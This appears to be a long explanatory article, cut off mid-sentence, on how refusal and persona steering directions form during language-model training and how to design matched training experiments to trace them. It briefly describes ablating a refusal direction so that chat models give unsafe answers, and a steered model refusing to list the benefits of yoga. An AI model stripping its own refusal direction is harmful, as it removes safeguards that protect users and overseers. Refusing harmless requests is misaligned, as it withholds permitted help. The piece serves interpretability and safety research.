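# Small controlled training runs as stand-ins for unreleased frontier checkpoints

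## What is a steering direction, and why does its origin matter?

A steering direction is a vector, a fixed list of numbers, that changes a language model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal activations or removes it from them. Researchers have found directions for refusing requests, flattery, rudeness and many other traits. Most of this work used finished models, which hold no record of when in training a direction formed or which part of the training text produced it.

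Saved copies of the model from the middle of training would help. A few developers of open models publish theirs, but the developers of closed frontier models, the leading commercial systems whose weights and training data are secret, do not. One substitute is a small replication, a small model that researchers train from scratch under controlled conditions to imitate one aspect of a larger model's training.

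### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. In a transformer, the usual design, every token has its own vector of activations, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. The residual stream is that running sum. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, for the token at position i:

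x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Since layers add to the stream, later layers can use what earlier ones added, and an experimenter can add something too. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers and uses a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token.

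### Training stages and checkpoints

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, selected body of text. According to its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the open model Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion, then trained further to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

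Post-training makes it one, usually by some mix of these methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations with good answers.
- Preference optimisation shows it pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. The common variant is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and strengthens whatever earns a high score, for instance a correct result in mathematics.

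Post-training stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, lists Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a branch of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Attributing a change to "post-training" therefore doesn't specify which stages the model went through or in what order.

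A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment of training. The experimenter chooses how often to save one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reruns the later stages of OLMo 2 1B, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates during midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 during DPO and every 200 steps during reinforcement learning. With only one checkpoint per stage, nobody can tell when during a stage a direction appeared.

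### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The standard recipe is the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the last few tokens before the answer begins. They averaged the activations of each group and subtracted:

r = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. They tested each on held-out instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other effect on the model. So a behavioural test was already part of choosing the direction.

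Activation addition puts the vector in, at the layer it came from:

x′ = x + r

Directional ablation takes it out, at every layer and every token. With r̂ for the vector scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and four prompts gave the activations below. The harmful prompts average (6, 3) and the harmless ones (3, −1), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

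| Prompt | Activation x | r̂ · x | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Harmful B | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmless A | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |
| Harmless B | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The third column cleanly separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so the direction is readable. After ablation, each harmful prompt has the same coordinates as a harmless one, so no later layer could tell them apart. Addition instead moves harmless B from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where harmful B was. Real activations never line up this neatly. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether later layers use the direction. A direction is steerable only if changing it changes what the model does, so a readable direction isn't necessarily steerable.

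### One refusal direction, or several

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating one direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the same vector made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The ablation left other abilities mostly intact. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 79.8% after the researchers built the ablation into its weights.

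On another set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) but only 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. This matters for the vector's origin because a model could learn about danger from almost any text.

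Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including declining to help with crime, declining a task the model cannot perform, and declining a question too vague to answer. They used three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. Some of that similarity is a ceiling effect, because at the strength reported for Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of all prompts.

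Ablation is more informative here. Across refusals of all kinds, ablating a direction from a single category never turned more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, while ablating a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%. So the question "when did the refusal direction form?" is incomplete without specifying which prompts were averaged to find the direction. Different kinds of refusal could well have developed differently during training.

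### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises the paper in which Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors. Given a trait's name and a plain-language description, an automated pipeline writes prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it, collects the model's responses to both, and takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The researchers then check the vector by steering with it. Adding the "sycophancy" vector, for example, should produce flattery. They focused on evil, sycophancy and making things up, in two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

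The averages here run over text that the model itself has written, whereas the refusal recipe needs only the prompt. A model that cannot yet write coherently has no measurable persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had to work around this in base models, which do not reliably follow instructions to play a part. They described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm"), let the model continue the story, and kept only continuations that a second model judged both coherent and in character. For steering they used

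h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ its length and μ the typical length of the steered model's own activations at that layer. The strength c is then a fraction of that length, so the same c means roughly the same push at two checkpoints whose activations differ in scale.

### Three hypotheses about origin

The *general-text hypothesis* is that the direction forms during pretraining on ordinary text. Novels, news and forum arguments are full of people who refuse, flatter and insult, and predicting their words requires some representation of what they are like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view, for personas, in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this *persona selection model*, the base model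 holds a distribution over possible Assistants, and each post-training example is evidence that raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant axis", a direction in activation space that already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. But they grant that post-training creates some representations from scratch. They add that reused representations may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of them. Their model also doesn't specify which pretraining text a character is learned from, and transcripts of earlier chatbots would fit it as well as novels.

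The *dialogue hypothesis* addresses that gap by proposing that refusals and assistant conversations in the pretraining text form the direction. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the web has filled up with chatbot output, including apologies and refusals. Developers also add such material deliberately. For example, the later stages of Olmo 3's base training use data chosen partly to strengthen instruction following. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and they suggested leaked ChatGPT text as a possible reason for two of them. A reader commented on the post that the pretraining data of Qwen2, the successor to one of those two, openly included instruction data. A base model may therefore have already trained on thousands of assistant conversations.

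The *post-training hypothesis* was the common assumption about refusal when Kissane and colleagues wrote against it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a mechanism for a version of it. Safety training pairs many different harmful prompts with answers that open alike, often with "I'm sorry". For the first token of the answer, the training signal at the last layer is

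g = −w + Wp

where w is the output vector of the token that the answer should start with, W holds the output vectors of all tokens, and p is the model's current prediction. Training moves activations against g, hence towards w. If every refusal starts with the same token, every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same w, and a single shared direction is what one would expect to find afterwards. Training acts on activations only by way of the weights, so this is an approximation, and the match that Labunets measured in OLMo 2 1B was partial.

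### What would tell them apart

The hypotheses make different predictions about which checkpoints contain a working direction. If general text is enough, the direction should appear during pretraining, even in a model that hasn't been trained on any assistant dialogues, and post-training should mainly change how strongly the model uses it. If dialogues are needed, the direction should appear only after the model has been trained on enough of them, perhaps in midtraining, and a base model trained on none should lack it. If post-training is needed, no direction should work in any base checkpoint, and one should appear once fine-tuning begins.

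In public checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors early in pretraining, while Labunets found a refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B only after the base stage. Neither result establishes the cause, and Labunets points out that the released checkpoints differ in data, objective and training history all at once. If assistant dialogues are scattered through the pretraining text from the start, the general-text and dialogue hypotheses both predict an early direction, so no series of checkpoints from that run can tell them apart. That requires training a model without the dialogues. The origin could also be mixed, with pretraining supplying a representation of harm that post-training then connects to refusing.

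Adding or ablating a direction shows what it does in the finished model's weights. Very different training histories can produce weights that respond alike, so these experiments can't determine which of the three hypotheses is correct. All three predict everything Arditi and colleagues observed in 2024.

A steering direction's origin affects where developers should intervene. If a harmful trait comes from general text, cleaning up the fine-tuning data will leave its direction in place. A developer would have to change the pretraining text or accept the direction and control its use. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. If the trait comes from assistant dialogues, developers can filter or rewrite a much smaller body of text. If the direction comes from post-training, the remedy may take little work. Labunets found that refusals with more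 varied openings were harder to ablate.

A direction's origin also affects how useful it is to study a base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give this as a reason for tracing persona vectors, since an auditor who examines a base model needs to know whether the findings will hold for the assistant built on it. Under the general-text hypothesis, they often should. Under the post-training hypothesis, an auditor could correctly find no refusal direction in the base model and learn nothing about how the assistant refuses.

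## How is a small with-and-without training experiment built?

The basic unit is a pair of training runs that differ only in one chosen aspect of the data. If only one model develops a working direction, that difference is the likely cause. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything else the same, which is never entirely possible.

### From a hypothesis to one difference

The dialogue hypothesis for refusal concerns a whole class of text, so the experimenter has to pick something narrower that a program can find, such as every passage in which a chatbot declines a request because the request is harmful. One run trains on these passages and the other doesn't. Both use the same architecture, initial weights, document order, number of updates and learning-rate schedule (which sets how large each update is).

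The choice of what to remove from the training data determines what the experimenter can conclude. If the experimenter removes only chatbot refusals and the direction still forms, the model could have learned it from people refusing things in novels. Removing human refusals as well would test a stronger claim but would require a much better filter.

Published experiments often change several things at once. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. The safety data combined request-and-refusal pairs, moral education, and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the refusals. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total.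 Sam and colleagues reply that their main effects don't rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. A cleaner test would give every run the same number of safety tokens at different times.

### Deleting, replacing or masking

An experimenter can delete the documents that contain refusals, replace them with something else, or keep them and mask their loss, meaning that the model reads the text but gets no training signal for predicting it. These are not equivalent, because each token has two roles in training. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate the roles by writing the training loss with two streams of text:

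L = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Here y is the tokens the model must predict, and c is the tokens it predicts them from. Ordinary training uses the same text for both, so every token is first a target and then context for the tokens after it.

Deletion removes both roles but changes the size of the corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where they added posts from the forum 4chan to a clean web corpus in steps from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens and the most toxic run was also the longest. If they had fixed the total, the amount of clean text would have shrunk instead. Deletion also moves all later documents forward, so the two runs no longer train on the same text at the same step.

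Replacement preserves length and position, but the model also learns from the new tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, an older open model design, on 9 billion tokens and replaced about 10% of them, using random tokens in some runs and plausible words chosen by a language model in others. Random tokens did more damage to the model's predictions on clean text when they served as training targets, while plausible words did more when they served as context. A model-written substitute in the middle of a document could therefore disturb what the model learns from the rest of it. Replacing the whole document with another human-written one of the same length avoids this.

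Loss masking leaves the masked text in context, so the model can still learn from it indirectly. If the experimenter masks only the assistant's refusal, the model still trains on the user's next message, perhaps "Why not?", and it can predict that message better if it represents the refusal. Masking everything from the refusal to the end of the document prevents this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) masked whole harmful documents in its filtered run. Each harmful document had its own training window, so no unmasked text followed it, and the filtered and unfiltered runs kept the same order of windows. The filtered run still had fewer predicted tokens, because the harmful documents made up 5.5% of the total.

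| Method | What stays equal | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete documents | The wording of the remaining text | Total length or amount of other text; which text arrives at which step |
| Replace documents | Length, positions and order | Whatever the replacement text teaches |
| Mask the loss | Text, length, positions and order | Number of predicted tokens; the refusal remains as context if unmasked text follows |

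The removal method can change how a model later learns to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining by deleting documents, by masking tokens, and by replacing tokens with a blank placeholder. They then trained each 1.8B chat model to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The placeholder model refused health questions about twice as often as a model with unfiltered pretraining, while the masked model refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with deleted documents learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Part of the gap may exist because the document filter and the token filter removed different text. Even so, a description of an experiment that removes refusals should include how they were removed.

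### The placebo condition

Removing refusals from a corpus also removes harmful topics, dialogue formatting, and first-person assistant text. The direction might depend on any of these. A placebo condition removes an equal amount of similar text that contains no refusals. If the direction weakens just as much under the placebo, the loss of refusals was not the cause.

No placebo matches in every respect, since ordinary assistant conversations have the right format and voice but the wrong topics, while news reports about crime have the right topics but the wrong format. The closest match is probably a conversation in which the assistant discusses a dangerous subject harmlessly, such as the history of a poison. Conversations in which the assistant helps with a crime would be a bad choice, because removing these examples of compliance could by itself make the model refuse more.

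Harmful topics are probably the most important thing to match across the two training sets. Rathi and Radford suspect that their filtered models learned to refuse by distinguishing familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well as probes on the unfiltered one, but were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, if the filter in a refusal experiment removes most discussion of weapons along with the refusals, later safety training may produce a "refusal direction" that partly represents unfamiliarity.

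Li and colleagues found that probes detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data, and that steering that model away from toxicity worked better, up to a point. But 4chan posts are also informal, quarrelsome and full of replies to other posts, and the experiment did not control for these traits. Adding the same amount of text from a civil but equally informal forum would have shown how much of the effect was due to toxicity. Minder and colleagues did include such controls in their smaller runs, replacing the first-person comments they had added to documents with third-person comments or plain summaries.

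### A two-by-two example

A model can encounter refusals in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. Training all four versions shows whether the two sources add up or depend on each other. Suppose the experimenter adds each model's own refusal direction at a fixed strength and counts how many harmless requests the model then refuses. Ablation would be a poor measure here, since a model that never refuses has no refusals to lose. The numbers are invented:

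| | No refusals in post-training | Refusals in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusals in pretraining** | 2% | 40% |
| **Refusals in pretraining** | 10% | 78% |

Adding refusals to the pretraining data raises the rate by 8 percentage points without refusals in post-training and by 38 points with them. The main effect of the pretraining data is the average of the two, 23 points. Adding refusals to the post-training data raises the rate by 38 points without refusals in pretraining and by 68 points with them, so the main effect of the post-training data is 53 points.

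The interaction is the difference between the differences, 38 − 8 = 30 points. An interaction this large makes the main effects misleading on their own, because no model in the table gained 23 points from its pretraining data. A better reading is that refusals in post-training are enough to produce a moderately effective direction, refusals in pretraining have little effect alone, and the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

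In their pure forms, the three hypotheses about origin would give simpler patterns (again invented, and with "refusals" meaning refusals by an assistant):

| Hypothesis | Neither | Pretraining only | Post-training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Dialogue | 2% | 60% | 2% | 60% |
| Post-training | 2% | 2% | 60% | 60% |

An interaction can also depend on the scale. In the first table, the 30-point interaction almost disappears when the refusal rates are converted to odds, the number of refusals per non-refusal. Without refusals in post-training, the pretraining data move the odds from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of about 5.4. With them, the odds go from 40:60 to 78:22, a factor of about 5.3. Both calculations are correct, so the experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results. The experimenter should choose the steering strength with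 the same care. If it is high enough to make every model refuse nearly everything, as happened with Joad and colleagues' directions in Gemma 2 9B, all four cells will be close to 100% and the data will seem to make no difference.

The four cells need only two pretraining runs, because the two models in each row can start from the same base model. A placebo adds a third row and a third run. But if one pretraining run is unusual by chance, the results for both models in its row shift, which looks exactly like an effect of the pretraining data. Only repeating the runs with other seeds can distinguish chance from a real effect.

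### Auditing the corpus

The training data for the "without" run must contain no refusals, because even a few may be enough to teach the model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages with only scraps of French in them, and it could still produce basic French. If refusals were left in, the direction would form in both runs, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that general text is enough to produce it.

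The easiest precaution is to use old text. Nothing written before November 2022 can contain ChatGPT's output, and C4, the clean corpus that Li and colleagues used, was already public in 2020. Old text still contains human refusals and some transcripts of cruder chatbots. With newer text, the experimenter can search for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", run a classifier over the rest, and read a random sample of the documents that passed.

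That last step is easy to leave out. Minder and colleagues used a stronger model to recheck documents that their safety classifier had flagged as harmful. Of 975 documents in the most severe class, the stronger model confirmed 2.7% and classified 61% as benign, including domain-registration records and safety data sheets. As they acknowledge, this audit doesn't measure what the classifier missed, because it covered only flagged documents. Misses are the bigger problem for a with-and-without experiment because they leave refusals in the training data, while false alarms only remove some ordinary text.

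A random sample can also miss many refusals. If a reader checks 3,000 documents and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). A corpus of 100 billion tokens, at about 1,000 tokens per document, holds 100 million documents, so as many as 100,000 might contain a refusal. There seems to be no published audit that counts stray refusals or chatbot transcripts in the corpus for an experiment of this kind.

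### Checkpoints and post-training

The experiment should save checkpoints most often at the start of training, when models change fastest. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that social stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B developed mostly within the first 7% of pretraining. The model's preferences began to track word associations in the training text by step 2,000. The main public run has only six checkpoints before step 30,000, so they also used an extra release from the same initial weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints per run, one every 10 billion tokens. That even spacing suited a study of benchmark scores but could easily miss the entire period in which a direction forms.

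For a training run of a 1.7B-parameter model lasting about 51,000 steps, one could save checkpoints at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and then at every thousandth step and the last. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes 3.4 gigabytes, so the 62 checkpoints take about 210 gigabytes. Extra checkpoints are useful wherever the data mix changes, such as at the start of midtraining.

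Measuring the model at step 0, before any training, gives a baseline for detecting onset. Harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, and even a random network carries some of that difference into its activations. A difference in means may therefore separate the two groups before the model has learned anything, and any test for onset has to allow for this. The step 0 measurements also check the setup, because paired runs start from identical weights and must give identical results there.

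After pretraining, every base model should be post-trained on the same examples in the same order, with the same learning rate. Minder and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their models so that separate tuning could not create differences. When the post-training data differ on purpose, as in the two-by-two design, matching the number of examples isn't enough, because the amount of text can still differ. Minder and colleagues compared two post-training sets with the same prompts and 300,000 examples each, but one had 76 million tokens of assistant text and the other had 119 million because its answers were longer. Refusals are often shorter than helpful answers, so a refusal experiment is likely to have the same problem.

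Using the same post-training recipe for every model also limits what a study can show. Sam and colleagues included refusals in post-training for all their instruction-tuned models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did too in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, where they gave 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Both studies therefore cover only the right-hand column of the two-by-two table, and neither shows how refusals in pretraining affect a chat model that never sees any in post-training.

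### What it costs

A standard estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to change the weights. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or about 1.0 × 10²¹, operations. The table compares this estimate with GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). One row comes from *Register Always Matters* (2025), which compares models trained on different kinds of web writing.

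| Run | Estimated operations | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1B on 20–26 billion tokens (Li and colleagues) | 1.2–1.5 × 10²⁰ | up to 192 (H100) |
| 1.7B on 100 billion (Minder and colleagues) | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 790 (GH200) |
| 1.7B on 100 billion (*Register Always Matters*) | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 10,752 (MI250X) |
| 3B on 500 billion (Minder and colleagues) | 9 × 10²¹ | 6,300 (GH200) |
| 7B on 210 billion (Madaan and colleagues) | 8.8 × 10²¹ | about 15,300 (A100) |

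The last figure comes from 256 GPUs running 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds each. Madaan and colleagues trained ten such models, which comes to about 153,000 GPU-hours. GPU-hours aren't comparable across machines. The two 1.7B runs involve the same amount of arithmetic, but one took almost 14 times as many GPU-hours, partly because each half of a dual-chip processor was counted as a GPU. Measuring the checkpoints can take much less compute than training the models. For *Register Always Matters*, benchmark tests on 50 checkpoints from each of 19 models took about 300 GPU-hours in all. Tests that require the model to write long answers would take more.

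Training pairs of models from scratch gives the strongest evidence, because the experimenter controls all the training text. It is the only one of the three options that can show whether a direction forms in a model whose training text never included an assistant's refusal. It requires a full pretraining run for every condition and every seed, which in practice keeps the models small.

Branching from a public checkpoint takes less compute than training from scratch. The experimenter copies a partly trained model and continues training one copy with refusals and one without. Minder and colleagues branched some of their own runs shortly before the end of pretraining, which took about 220 GPU-hours for the 1.7B model, though they note that much of this went to padding that better packing would avoid. A branch can show what late refusals add to a model, but if the public model was already trained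 on thousands of chatbot transcripts, both copies inherit that training. Branching earlier reduces this problem but takes more compute.

Researchers can avoid pretraining by using released suites of models. Chang and colleagues describe DataDecide as offering 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens from each of 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. Some recipes leave out a single source; Yahia and colleagues list one without Reddit and one without FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. The recipe without FLAN can help test whether instruction data matter, but FLAN is not a set of refusals, and leaving it out changes much else. PolyPythias repeats training with different seeds at several small model sizes; Yahia and colleagues used its 410-million-parameter models, with ten seeds. The suite has no "without" condition, so it can't identify a cause, but it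 shows how much a measurement varies when the data stay the same.

| Option | Extra pretraining per condition | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from scratch | A full run | Whether the chosen data are needed at all | Cost, hence small models |
| Branches from a public checkpoint | A fraction of a run | What the data add late in training | Both branches inherit the earlier text |
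| DataDecide | None | Whether broad changes of source matter | No recipe isolates refusals |
| PolyPythias | None | How much results vary between seeds | No difference in data |

### Is there such a study for refusal?

No published study of refusal appears to combine matched runs, a placebo, refusals varied in both pretraining and post-training, and a measurement of the refusal direction at every checkpoint. Labunets measured the refusal direction across OLMo checkpoints but had no matched run without refusals. Li and colleagues varied the pretraining data and tested a steering direction, but for toxicity and only in finished models. Sam and colleagues included refusals in their pretraining mix but used probes on finished models rather than tracking a refusal direction.

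Minder and colleagues' controls come closest to what this experiment needs, and their pretraining checkpoints are public. Anyone could compute a refusal direction at each checkpoint of their filtered and unfiltered runs without training a new model, but that would test the effect of harmful documents in general, not of refusals. To test refusals specifically, three new 1.7B runs (with refusals, without them, and with the placebo) would take a total of about 2,400 GPU-hours per seed on the same hardware. Post-training would add little, since one pass over a dataset as large as theirs takes about 0.15% of the compute of a pretraining run.

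## How can you tell when a direction has appeared?

Experimenters need a test for a direction's presence before they can use a series of checkpoints to find when it appeared. Researchers use several tests, which can give very different times for the same training run.

### Three things to date

At each checkpoint, an experimenter can check whether a direction is readable, whether it is steerable, and whether the unmodified model shows the behaviour when prompted. To test for refusal, the experimenter sends harmful requests and counts how many the model declines. For personas, Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the share of continuations of their character descriptions that clearly expressed the trait, which they call the pass rate.

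These abilities can appear at different times. A model could learn to separate harmful from harmless text well before it refuses any request, because recognising that a passage is about a crime helps predict the next word. Steering can also work while the behaviour is still rare. In OLMo 3 7B, the pass rate mostly rose during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. A claim that a direction "appeared at step 10,000" is therefore incomplete without the test used to detect it.

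### How AUROC measures readability

The usual measure of readability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each prompt's score, r̂ · x, is how far its activation x extends along the direction r̂. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three harmful prompts score 7, 5 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. The harmful prompt has the higher score in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing all the scores by 100 would give the same result, because only their order counts. A high AUROC can therefore come from a difference too small to affect anything the model does.

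Separation between harmful and harmless prompts can also come from their wording, which affects even an untrained model's activations. If "steal" and "weapon" occur mostly in the harmful prompts, the resulting direction will also separate new prompts that use similar words.

### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 7B

Maruyama and Pace (2026) encountered this problem in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained model to the final chat model. Ten cover the first 9,000 steps. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each of seven categories, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violation, they used 1,000 harmful prompts to compute a difference in means and about 150 others to test it. All measurements used layer 15,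 which had the highest AUROC in the final model.

AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. This lowered AUROC at early checkpoints to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories. AUROC for violence and privacy stayed near 1 even in the untrained model, which had not learned what either means, so the rewriting must have left other cues in place.

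A stricter test used matched prompts that Wang and colleagues had built from two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one that has the same structure. For example, "Explain how to poison a dog" might be paired with "Explain how to wash a dog". On these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and AUROC rose more steadily with training. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, so that their sentence structure differed, early scores went up again. An untrained model can evidently separate prompts by their form as well as by their words.

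The problem depends on the dataset. A truthfulness direction tested on statements about cities did not start near the ceiling. Maruyama and Pace think this dataset probably contains fewer shortcuts, though they had no matched prompts to check this.

They also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and recomputed the direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the spread between shuffles grew at later checkpoints. A single shuffle is a poor control because it can score high or low by luck.

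In the steering experiments, directions from six checkpoints were added to the final chat model, which refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions without steering. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made it write nonsense, and scaling them to the size of the activations did not give reliable control over refusal. From about step 100,000 (some 420 billion tokens, or 7% of pretraining), directions had modest but predictable effects. Directions from post-training checkpoints worked much better. Even a small push towards harmfulness greatly increased refusals, though pushing the other way lowered them only slightly. Harmfulness may be just one of the model's reasons for refusing, so refusal is an imperfect measure of a harmfulness direction.

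The study ran every steering test on the final model, so its results show whether directions transfer to that model but not when the checkpoints themselves became steerable. An early direction might work in its own checkpoint but fail in the final model because training has rearranged the activations. Maruyama and Pace did find that the harmfulness direction changed most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The study also chose the layer using the final model, which may have put early checkpoints at a disadvantage. To date steerability, researchers need to add each direction to the checkpoint it came from, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

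### A good probe can be a bad steering vector

Even within one checkpoint, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose a model represents each token with two numbers. The first rises with both harmfulness and prompt length, while the second rises only with length. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the length and leaves only harmfulness, so the best direction for reading is (1, −1). But if harmful and harmless prompts are equally long on average, their averages differ only in the first number, and the difference in means is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would change the second number, which tracks only length, as much as the first.

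Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes in three chat models. They used the family

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, like the subtraction in the example. As λ grows, w approaches the plain difference in means. They compared steering effects at equal disturbance to unrelated text.

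The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best reading direction steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, but directions closer to the difference in means steered better. The best reading direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 cases across layers, models and the two concepts.

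*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting the probe to directions with large effects on later layers is a partial remedy. This improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama. Median classification accuracy across models fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so most of the information the probe had used was still available without the directions that have little effect. Even so, a probe's confidence may not predict the effect of steering in a particular case. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between the two on medical questions (r = −0.002).

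An onset study should therefore steer with the difference in means, even if another probe classifies better. It should also run the steering test at checkpoints where AUROC is low, since a difference in means with a mediocre AUROC can still steer well.

### Making steering strength comparable

Activations change in length during training, especially early on. Suppose an experimenter adds the same vector, of length 40, at two checkpoints where the typical activation has length 20 and 200, respectively. The vector is twice as long as the typical activation at the first checkpoint and a fifth as long at the second. The first model might write gibberish and the second might barely change, even if both contain an equally good direction.

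The formula from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, in which μ is the typical activation length, removes this difference:

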